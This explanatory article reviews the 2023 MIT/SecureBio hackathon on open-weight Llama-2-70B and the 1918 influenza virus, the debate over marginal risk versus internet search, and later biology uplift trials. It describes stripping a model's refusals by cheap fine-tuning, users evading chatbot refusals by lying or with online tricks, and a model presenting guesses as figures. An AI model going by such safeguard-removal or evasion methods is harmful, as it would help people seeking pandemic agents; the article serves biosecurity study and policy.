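# Open model weights and pandemic risk: the 2023 study by Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues and the dispute over marginal risk

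## What the 2023 study tested and found

In October 2023 Anjali Gopal, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, posted a preprint about a hackathon in which 17 people posed as bioterrorists. The participants asked two versions of the same language model how to obtain and release the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. One was Llama-2-70B as Meta had published it, trained to refuse dangerous requests. The other was a copy altered to try to answer any request. The team concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models will spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents, however carefully companies safeguard the models first. Critics soon replied that the team had not measured what the same people could have found with a search engine.

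### Open weights, safeguards and uplift

A trained language model is stored as a very large set of numbers called weights (about 70 billion in Llama-2-70B), which determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and has users send their questions to its own service, where it can watch for misuse, refuse requests or shut accounts. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. People often call these open-weight models "open source", usually wrongly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that Meta's Llama models come with a restrictive licence and without the code used to train them.

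Open release lets researchers and small firms study and adapt models they could not afford to train, and it lets people keep sensitive data on their own machines. It is also irreversible, because removing a model from a hosting site does not delete the copies people have already saved, and a developer who later finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the correction.

Safeguards are the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that block its answers. Filters usually run separately from the model, on the developer's servers, so someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The trained refusals come with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can undo them by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of data. Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour at low cost, and developers also use it to teach the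 refusals in the first place.

Uplift is how much more people with a model can do than people without it. The comparison is difficult because it needs a baseline, which is usually internet access without a language model. If people with a search engine get as far in two hours as people with a chatbot, there is no uplift, even if the chatbot's answers look alarming.

### The authors and their funder

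Esvelt, who drafted the paper, leads a research group at the MIT Media Lab. In *Kevin Esvelt Granted Tenure*, the lab's announcement of his tenure from July 2026, colleagues credit him with work on ecological engineering, pandemic preparedness and the governance of new biotechnologies. He invented the CRISPR-based gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a wild population. According to *Kevin Esvelt*, a profile by the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, he also co-founded SecureBio and the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

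Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with programmes on biosecurity and risks from advanced AI, funded the study. It continued to support the group with a grant of $4 million over three years, dated November 2024 (Open Philanthropy, *SecureBio — General Support*). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues came to language models from biosecurity, already worried about pandemic risk. In 2022, Esvelt had published a paper on preparing for a future in which thousands of people can release new pandemics. The group described themselves as makers of open-source software and outspoken advocates of transparent research, and wrote that they profoundly regretted what they had found.

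### The classroom exercise of June 2023

Four months before the preprint, members of the same group had published a smaller, looser test. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described one hour of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. ("Dual-use" knowledge is knowledge that people can use for good or harm.) Students without a scientific background and instructors formed three groups of three or four and asked chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic. People with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. Each group had one computer for the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (capped at 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open models, and the students could run web searches on their own devices.

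Within an hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that specialists also count among the most threatening, explained in general terms how scientists obtain such viruses, and offered suggestions for people without laboratory skills. One of the three groups met no refusals, and the other two got past occasional refusals with tricks they had found online.

Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. A one-hour classroom exercise is thin evidence for that claim, and they openly acknowledged its limits. In their methods note, they described the work as a qualitative exercise, "not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments", with no detailed records. Their evidence was what the three groups reported at the end of the hour. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet walk a non-expert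 through reliably causing a pandemic. They attributed this mostly to how little is publicly known about which agents would cause one, and less to the limits of the models.

The exercise did show fairly clearly that the safeguards of early 2023 were weak, including those on closed models. The obvious response is to build better safeguards, and the hackathon was designed to test whether that would still work after a developer published the weights.

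### How the hackathon worked

Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues told participants to state their malicious intentions in every prompt so that an existing model could stand in for a future one with perfect safeguards. The study examined the claim that a future model could be safe to publish if its safeguards were good enough, and no perfectly safeguarded model existed to test. A real terrorist would presumably lie, and the classroom groups had shown that a little lying was very effective. But even a 2023 model refuses nearly every request from someone who announces a plan for mass murder, as a perfectly safeguarded model would refuse a terrorist who hid that plan. If an altered copy of the same model then answers the person who announces the plan, the quality of the original safeguards has made no difference.

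The target was the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had reconstructed and described in the research literature by 2005. It suited the purpose because it is notorious and yet not very likely to start a pandemic now: people today carry some immunity from its descendants, which still circulate. The authors put the chance that it would fail to spread at about 95 per cent. They had made a similar judgement in the classroom paper, where they thought it tolerable to publicise the vulnerability because none of the viruses in question was likely to take off. The remaining 5 per cent is not nothing, though. Soice and colleagues had calculated that a release with a 5 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, at a tenth of the historical fatality rate, would still kill a million people in expectation. (That implies some 20 million deaths if the virus did spread.)

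The organisers recruited 17 people and gave each of them between one and three hours with both versions of the model, side by side. The study calls the version with its safeguards Base and the altered one Spicy. Participants could also search the web, so their results came from using a model and a search engine together. No group had a search engine alone.

The team built Spicy from a published copy of Llama-2-70B that an outside developer had tuned to stop refusing requests. They then tuned it further on virology papers to test whether a small amount of specialist training would make it a better guide.

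Emily Soice, first author of the classroom paper, led the event, and several colleagues scored the chat logs afterwards against a checklist of the key information a person would need for each of several possible routes to the virus. Esvelt had mapped the routes and drawn up the checklist. When participants had failed to get an item, the authors asked Spicy for it themselves to see whether the model could provide it.

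This second step means that the scoring measured two different things. The information participants extracted is evidence of what people can do with a model. The authors already knew the answers, so they could ask Spicy the right questions and tell when a reply was correct, which makes its replies to them evidence of what the model contains. A novice may never think to ask those questions.

Gopal and colleagues did not publish the checklist. They also left the detailed chat logs out of the paper, but offered to consider requests case by case from readers with a legitimate interest. Their caution is understandable, because a complete list of what one needs to know is itself hazardous. But it means outsiders cannot check whether the items were the right ones, or how generously the team marked half-correct answers.

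### Results

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely, and the other six departed from them to some degree. These departures matter mainly for Base, because Base represents a perfectly safeguarded model only when the user is openly malicious.

Base almost always refused to answer, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. Spicy summarised scientific papers, proposed search terms and estimated budgets for people who had just told it that they wanted to cause a pandemic. All but one of the participants found Spicy much more helpful than Base. This is limited evidence of the quality of Spicy's answers, because a model that attempts an answer will seem more helpful than one that declines, even if many of its answers are poor.

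Spicy often invented facts and scientific citations, and participants lost considerable time chasing them. None of the 17 participants obtained everything on the checklist for any route, though one came very close. Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues wrote that Spicy had provided some participants with nearly all the key information. This is accurate, but "key information" means the items on the checklist, and nobody was asked to do any laboratory work.

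The authors did better with Spicy than their participants had. In their own tests, the model could guide a user through the most accessible route in about 30 minutes, provided that the user could recognise and ignore wrong answers. This is trivial for an expert but may be most of the difficulty for a novice, since someone who can reliably spot a false statement about virology already knows a fair amount of virology. The 30-minute figure therefore applies to a well-informed user and does not show how long a novice would need.

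The extra tuning on virology papers made no appreciable difference to Spicy's performance. Perhaps Llama 2 had already learned what those papers contain, or perhaps the tuning, which cost only about $20, was too slight; the hackathon results don't show which. Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues warned that people could fine-tune published models to remove safeguards and to strengthen specialist knowledge, but their experiment supported only the warning about safeguards.

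The study showed that a model's refusals can be removed for little money. Training Llama-2-70B cost millions of dollars, while tuning away its refusals cost about $200. Other users don't have to spend even that, because one person can tune the model and post the result. The team itself started from a model that someone else had tuned and posted. Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues noted that such versions of some open models had appeared within days of release.

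### The argument in numbered premises

The paper's conclusion is about models that did not exist in 2023, so the hackathon alone cannot support it. The steps of the argument are roughly as follows.

1. Some future models will know enough biology, and explain it well enough, to guide a person without training to a pandemic agent. The experiment assumed this.
2. When a developer publishes the weights of a model, other people can remove its safeguards at little cost. The experiment supports this for Llama 2, through the price and the behaviour of Spicy, and assumes that it will hold for later models with stronger safeguards.
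3. A model without its safeguards will try to answer people who say openly that they mean to kill. The experiment tested this directly, and for Llama 2 the answer was yes.
4. Nobody can recall weights once they are public. This needed no experiment.
5. Some people want to cause mass death, and lack of knowledge is a large part of what now stops them. The experiment assumed this too.
6. Therefore releasing the weights of sufficiently capable models will spread the ability to obtain pandemic agents.

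Jeff Kaufman, who worked at SecureBio but not on this study, made much the same distinction within days of the preprint. Kaufman (2023), in *Public Weights?*, thought it was unclear whether the paper's message was that publishing weights lets others strip the safeguards or that models of the day, once stripped, already help people towards a pandemic. He judged that it had shown the first "pretty well" and had left the second open. He also found the design awkward, because asking a model some dangerous questions is enough to find out whether it will answer them. Putting 17 people in front of it for a few hours makes sense only if one also wants to know how much the model helps them, and the hackathon was not set up to measure that.

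Premises 2 and 3 have the best support, although premise 2 is well supported only for trained refusals and much less so for safeguards in general. Gopal and colleagues wrote that releasing the weights of advanced models would spread dangerous knowledge "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were, but trained refusal was the only safeguard they tested. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Soice and colleagues had recommended. They estimated that removing under 1 per cent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing does not supply facts it never learned, and an attacker would find it harder to teach the model those facts. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering the data can resist hostile fine-tuning ten times as effectively as defences added after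 training, though it may reduce the model's useful abilities.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1, for which the hackathon provides only weak evidence. Llama 2 evidently contained most of the items on the checklist but also made up a good deal, and a better model could be expected to contain more and make up less. Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues wrote that current models had arguably not yet crossed the threshold at which uncontrolled release does more harm than good, but that future models would. Kaufman explained this forecast by arguing that the information is public but scattered, so most people would struggle to assemble it, but could do so with the help of an experienced virologist willing to answer any question. He thought open models were likely to be able to provide that help within a few years. His view combines a forecast about how fast models will improve with a judgement that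 advice is what a would-be attacker lacks, and an experiment on Llama 2 in 2023 could not confirm either.

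## The missing comparison with internet search

Kaufman left open whether Llama 2, once stripped of its safeguards, already helped people towards a pandemic. To settle that, someone has to estimate how likely a would-be attacker is to succeed with the model, estimate how likely the same person is to succeed without it, and subtract. The result is the marginal risk of releasing the model:

marginal risk = P(success with the released model) − P(success with the baseline)

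The hackathon gives a rough idea of the first term, at least for the information-finding part of the task, but no figure for the second.

### Three baselines

Whether open models add risk can depend entirely on the baseline. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a brief for policymakers, named closed models and technologies that existed before language models as baselines. They called the evidence of marginal risk "quite limited". In a longer paper a few months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) kept both baselines and allowed for "other relevant reference points". The obvious one to add is the open models that people have already downloaded.

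Internet search alone is the right baseline for judging whether language models matter at all. Closed models, which anyone can already query through a company's service, are the baseline for judging what publishing the weights adds. The open models already in circulation are the baseline for judging what one more release adds.

These questions could easily have had different answers for Llama 2 in October 2023. Kaufman noted that GPT-4, a closed model, was significantly better. The classroom groups had also got help from chatbots despite their safeguards. An attacker willing to lie to a chatbot might therefore have gained nothing from Llama 2's weights, even if chatbots in general were much more useful than a search engine.

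Comparing each release only with earlier open models can miss a large total increase in risk, though, because each model may be only slightly better than the last.

### What the contrast between Base and Spicy measures

*Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access* (2023), by Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, describes a hackathon with none of these baselines. Every participant had both models and the web.

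Base and Spicy differ mostly in how readily they answer. Both come from the same trained model and contain much the same information. A co-author later explained online that when the team used prompts to get a copy of Base to stop refusing, Spicy did not provide appreciably more information than that copy.

Base is also a poor substitute for a closed model, because it represented perfect safeguards only when users were openly malicious. A closed model's real users can lie, and one participant got Base to help by disguising the purpose of the questions. No participant worked with only Base and a search engine, so the hackathon can't show how far a person gets after a refusal. It also can't show what a new release adds to the open models already available, because the team built Spicy from a model that was already on the web.

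Participants' accounts suggest that they used the models and internet search closely together. One wrote that the models mostly helped as a starting point for searching, because the papers they named were often fake. That participant got search terms from the model and found the papers with a search engine, so a score for their progress reflects help from both tools.

### 1a3orn's two conditions

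The longest criticism came in early November 2023 from a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, who thought that anyone proposing to ban powerful open models because of biological weapons had to show at least two things. First, the models must provide information that people cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos. Second, a lack of such information must be a significant part of what stops people from making these weapons. If the main obstacle is materials or laboratory work, a better source of information will not help much.

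1a3orn had set out to check every reference about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish. The paper cited only one experiment on whether chatbots help people obtain pandemic agents, the classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, which other policy documents also cited. That exercise had no group that used only internet search. 1a3orn added the hackathon preprint, which came out during the writing, as another example of the same fault.

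The policy paper relied on the classroom exercise, not the hackathon, but the complaint applies to both, because readers took them as evidence about risk when neither had measured what the models added beyond internet search. Some of those who replied thought this unfair, because the policy paper said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky. 1a3orn agreed that the distinction between current and future models deserved more attention, but answered that the paper recommended action soon while its factual claims were about an indefinite future.

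1a3orn criticized the hackathon's reasoning by imagining a world in which nobody had invented good internet search until 2020. Worried biologists could have run a similar event with a search engine, watched the participants learn alarming things, and warned that future search engines would be better still. Few people would have concluded that search engines should be illegal. The analogy is a good objection to the experiment, since almost any useful source of information would produce the same result. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion, because a sufficiently good tutor might be dangerous in a way that a list of links is not.

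1a3orn reasoned that if other obstacles make up 99.9 per cent of the difficulty, a language model can remove only the remaining 0.1 per cent. But an attacker has to get through every stage, and if the stages are independent, the chances multiply. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of finding the right information by search and a 90 per cent chance with a model, and that one in a thousand people who have the information can then do the rest. The model raises the overall chance of success from 5 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000. The absolute increase is tiny, as 1a3orn would expect, but the chance nearly doubles, and it would do so however hard the later stages were. Whether an extra 4 in 10,000 matters depends on how many people try and how many would die if one succeeded.

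1a3orn also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded much of this literature, and suggested that the missing control group could be either an honest oversight in the design of the experiments or a case of a funder getting the conclusions it wanted. One reply mentioned that the same funder had also paid for research that found AI contributes little to biological risk. The lack of a control group is a flaw regardless of the motives or who funded the work.

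### What people guessed a control group would show

Kaufman wanted a follow-up study that included a group without a language model. He added in *Public Weights?* that even this comparison would be imperfect, because a real attacker could take a biology class, read textbooks or pay an expert to answer questions, and an experiment lasting a few hours allows none of that.

He guessed that people without a model would do "quite a bit worse", but a prediction market he had set up on the question put the chance of this at only 17 per cent. In an online discussion named after the preprint, *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access*, a commenter who had used Llama 70B and found it full of errors guessed the reverse, that people with Google would probably do better. The commenter could be right, given how much time the participants lost on invented facts and citations.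 These are only guesses, but informed readers of the same paper disagreed about whether Llama 2's uplift was positive or negative.

### Six steps for judging a misuse study

Open models can produce accurate information about pandemic pathogens, which alarms some readers. Others are reassured that the same information is on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought that researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions from these facts because nobody had spelled out the comparison. They proposed six steps that a full analysis of misuse should cover, and scored seven earlier studies against them, each on a different kind of misuse. For biosecurity they chose the second version of the hackathon preprint.

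| Step | What a study should do | Verdict on the hackathon paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat identification | Say who might misuse the model, and how | Clear: people without training obtaining pandemic pathogens |
| Existing risk | Describe the danger without open models | Missing |
| Existing defences | Describe what already protects society, and how well | Partial: covers immunity and scarce skills, omits controls on buying materials |
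| Evidence of marginal risk | Compare the model with a baseline | Missing: no comparison with the internet, no evidence on how well closed models' safeguards hold |
| Ease of defence | Ask how far new defences could reduce the added risk | Missing: proposes liability and insurance without evidence that they would work |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | State and examine what the conclusion depends on | Missing |

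The last verdict seems a bit harsh. The preprint states that it extrapolates from Llama 2 to better models, and it raises the objection that the information is public. But it doesn't examine either point at length, and there is no dispute about the fourth step.

Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete, but noted that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. A study can be sound as far as it goes and still fail, on its own, to show that open models add risk. For biological weapons, they found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk, which does not mean that the risk is low.

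Their framework doesn't always clear open models, though one might suspect it was built to, since their author list includes people from Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which all have an interest in open release. When applied to sexual images made of real people without their consent, it finds a considerable marginal risk from open models, with documented victims and no easy defence. Nobody had that kind of evidence for biology in early 2024.

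The framework gives no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only dangers that people have already thought of. Its authors acknowledge both limits.

A year later, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found that its studies were few, often speculative, and limited in method and openness. (The authors included Kapoor, Bommasani, and staff of Cohere and Mistral AI, two companies that publish model weights.) Their table lists four studies in which people tried to plan attacks with a model. It omits the hackathon but includes the classroom exercise, the only one of the four without an internet comparison. The other three all relied on the same outside contractor, and one of them, from a model developer, did not state how many people took part.

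Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. The studies in their table had tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and older models, so the conclusion does not apply to the models of late 2026. Their criticism of the research methods is less dated. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain from intention to the release of a pathogen, because access to information is an early stage and nobody had measured how help at that stage changes the chance of completing the later ones.

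The two sides use the same number for those later stages, and both trace it to Esvelt. Gopal and colleagues wrote that "as many as" 30,000 researchers may have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus, to show how accessible the technology has become. Peppin and colleagues cited estimates that limit the necessary skills and materials to "only" 30,000 people as a sign that the barriers remain formidable.

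### The second version and the authors' concessions

Gopal and colleagues first titled their preprint, dated 25 October 2023, "Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?" In a revision dated 1 November, they added "future" before "large language models" and reworded the abstract. A co-author wrote that they had changed the language mainly in response to comments about the missing Google baseline, to make clear that they worried much more about future models.

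The new title fits the argument better, but the argument it describes relies less on the experiment. Yet the second version still says that its results "demonstrate" that more capable models will help malicious actors cause pandemics unless properly safeguarded. The results can't demonstrate this, though they can make it seem more likely to someone who already expects models to improve.

One of the authors, posting as a_g, agreed in a reply to 1a3orn that a search control would have made the work substantially more rigorous. The team had discussed one beforehand and decided against it "for various reasons", which a_g did not give. The author conceded that without this control, the paper does not support the claim that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The author also accepted that the team could perhaps have made its argument without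 any experiment, but thought policymakers would have found the argument less clear if the paper had only reported that experts could get a model to guide them.

According to a_g, the team was considering adding a control group after the fact. This was still possible because the paper had left out most details of the routes to the virus. a_g wrote that late controls might be somewhat biased, but not toward an alarming result, presumably because people searching the web could by then find the paper itself. The team does not seem to have published such a follow-up, and Peppin and colleagues' table does not list one. Other researchers have run trials with an internet-only group, including a laboratory trial whose results Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters to predict in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

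### The cheap expert tutor

Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues kept their main claim. Their preprint already contained a reply to the objection that everything is on the internet: "our claim is not that LLMs provide information that is otherwise unattainable". They agreed that enough public information exists to map several feasible routes, but argued that a model makes this easier because it can tutor people across many fields and help them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible.

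The claim that a model makes information easier to get is reasonable, but it makes the missing baseline matter more. If the model supplied information that nobody could get any other way, a search group would be unnecessary because it would score zero. Showing that the information is easier to get with a model requires a comparison, and the natural way to test it would have been to give some participants the same few hours and only a search engine.

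In the online exchange, a_g argued that treating language models as a way to retrieve text misses the point, because the best of them already work as cheap experts. As a newcomer to a synthetic biology laboratory, a_g had rarely needed to ask how to hold an instrument. The useful questions were those a beginner takes to a senior graduate student, such as which method to use and how to tell whether it has worked, and a model can probably answer many of them. Next, a_g asked the sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical or biological research over the next three to ten years. Anyone who declines the bet has to explain why weapons research would be different. It also seemed inconsistent to a_g that 1a3orn credited future open models with possible cures for cancer while judging their dangers by the models of 2023.

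1a3orn replied that a closed model will answer those questions too. Most of what a beginner asks in a laboratory sounds innocent and usually is, and 1a3orn estimated that a person could phrase more than 80 per cent of the relevant questions innocently. If that kind of help is the danger, keeping weights private does not remove it, and a consistent policy would have to stop all language models from teaching laboratory biology. 1a3orn added that someone who cannot think of an innocent way to ask a question is unlikely to make a biological weapon with or without help.

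Both arguments can be right because they use different baselines. The tutor argument compares language models with search, and it gives a plausible reason to expect uplift once the models are good enough. 1a3orn's reply doesn't rule out that uplift, since it compares open models with closed ones. In fact, 1a3orn assumes that a closed model would tutor an attacker nearly as well. The stronger the tutor argument is, the more danger closed models pose too, unless their developers can tell an attacker from a student.

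a_g came to roughly this view, and thought that identity checks and safeguards on closed services could deal with a significant part of the risk while keeping most of the benefit. A company can look at a customer's whole history, in which a series of harmless questions may add up to something worrying. But this is an advantage over open weights only if companies do look and determined users cannot evade detection. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that people had already broken the safeguards of closed models, and that the preprint offered no evidence on how well those safeguards worked.

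## What trials with an internet-only control group have found

In January 2024, three months after the hackathon, two organisations reported studies in which some participants could use only the internet. Both studies asked participants to plan a biological attack on paper.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) report a study at RAND, an American policy research institute. The 36 participants, who included experts, students and novices, worked in small teams. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models, which the report calls A and B. On average, attack plans from teams with model A scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and those from teams with model B scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, and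 no team wrote a workable plan. But each team produced only one plan, so the study had far fewer than 36 data points and could have detected only a very large effect. The models were also public versions, and their refusals slowed some teams.

OpenAI's study was larger. In *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), Patwardhan and colleagues recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave some of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. They used a research version of GPT-4 that refused less than the public one. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness scores were higher by 0.82 and 0.41. These differences were not statistically significant either.

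### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out. By 2025, the few studies that had tested people in a laboratory were short or had ten participants or fewer. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then ran a trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

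The participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks, chosen to resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the organisers used only harmless or low-risk materials. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them what the equipment was for. They had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

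People in the model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The internet group had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, but the organisers blocked chatbots and the AI summaries on search pages. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

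The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% |
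| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four participants with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group. If Active Site had run only the model arm, as the hackathon's organisers in effect did, it could have accurately reported that four people with almost no laboratory experience had learned the main steps of making a virus in eight weeks with the help of chatbots. That report would have been alarming, and most readers would have credited the chatbots.

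The cell culture task, which involved growing cells, shows the same pattern with larger numbers. In the model arm, 53 people succeeded. About 43 of them would have succeeded at the internet arm's rate, so roughly ten of the successes are attributable to the models. That estimate is uncertain because the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, and people with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

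### How much uplift the trial could have missed

The trial's null result doesn't rule out a large effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants, they assumed that 18.8 per cent of the internet arm and 40.4 per cent of the model arm would complete the core tasks. Forecasters in the companion study by Parry and colleagues expected 12 and 27 per cent. With only nine successes in all, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

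Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the assumptions of the analysis hold, the true value has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range, and the probability that models help at all is about 86 per cent.

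People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. The team broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and the models of mid-2025 seem unlikely to give novices a very large one on tasks like these. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, because people may get better at using models, and software built on them may make them more useful.

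The participants were not especially skilled at using the models. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded a picture to a model, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with access came to see the models as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that models would have helped.

### Wrong advice on the cloning task

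The internet-only group did slightly better in the cloning task, which involved assembling DNA. Before any hands-on work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a stock list and a suitable way to join them, which a language model ought to be good at.

In the original count, 60 people in the model arm requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 completed the task. This suggested that 44 people had known what to use but failed at the bench. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans that SecureBio and RAND published in November 2026, largely contradicted this. It drew on the chat transcripts and the participants' notebooks, which showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a combination that could not work,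 and another four had the right pieces but an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41 per cent instead of the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with models made their first request sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. The reanalysis shows how much the wrong suggestions mattered, which makes poor manual technique a less complete explanation for the low success rate.

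This recount can't show how many more people would have succeeded with good advice. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, those who used the wrong pieces might have failed at the bench anyway. The 29 were also not a random sample. People careful enough to catch a model's mistake may also be more careful with a pipette, in which case 41 per cent is too high an estimate for the rest. Even among the 29, 17 failed. One would need the same recount for the internet arm, where 14 people completed the task, to find out whether bad advice left people worse off than searching would have.

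The reanalysis also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a future trial could find more uplift. This seems right, at least for cloning, where the errors were in the advice itself. Only another trial can measure how much a novice's results at the bench improve with better advice.

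### Larger gains on computer-based tasks

A study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, found much larger effects with models from the same period. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions and exercises to solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved task.

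They reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly overstates the effect. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. That is still a large improvement, and the whole interval is well above 1. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four test sets for which the team had expert scores. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, for example, they averaged 0.277, against 0.222 for the experts and 0.051 for novices without models.

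The comparison with experts favours the novices, who were allowed at least an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The sample is also smaller than the number of test sets suggests, because the same ten people, none with a scientific background, answered all the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the coding exercises, usually one each. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few people found some of the published questions online.

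The models gave no advantage on one long virology exercise, where novices without them averaged 0.582 and novices with them averaged 0.534. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given all the participants the key research paper, so nobody had to find it. If that's right, much of the models' value on such tasks may come from helping novices find the right source. The evidence is weak, though, because the organisers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this exercise and the models sometimes refused to help.

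The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that some of the novices overruled good answers. This also helps to explain why the study's results differed from Active Site's. In the Scale AI study, an expert had already written the question in the right technical terms, and a novice could give it to a model almost unchanged. A novice in a laboratory whose cells are dying for no obvious reason must work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues explain in much the same way why their results fell short of what people had expected from test scores.

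### Experts with and without models

Developers run their own trials and usually report them in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's earlier trials, each with about eight to ten novices, found notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those results contributed to the company's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

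Experts seem to gain as well. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates who used the model did 1.97 times as well on a virus-reconstruction planning task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of 33 such biologists, reported in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the average score was 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, a significant difference. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully viable. Like the 2024 studies, these trials measured what people could write down. No comparable trial seems to have tested experts in a laboratory, although they are better able than novices to use a model's advice there.

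Some of the expert evidence has no control group. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and then rated its uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model's advice saves an expert meaningful time. A score of 0 means the model offers nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The scale therefore includes a comparison with search, but each expert had to imagine the search instead of watching somebody attempt it.

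In a second exercise, five biologists with doctorates planned a defence against an engineered crop disease, working with specialists in using language models. The best team of generalists outscored one of the two teams that included plant disease specialists. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. They may be right, but in the Active Site trial, people without models became more confident over eight weeks that models would have helped them, while people with models became less confident that the models were helping.

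Anthropic's testers also found that the model was too optimistic and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Many of the novices in the cloning task probably did the same.

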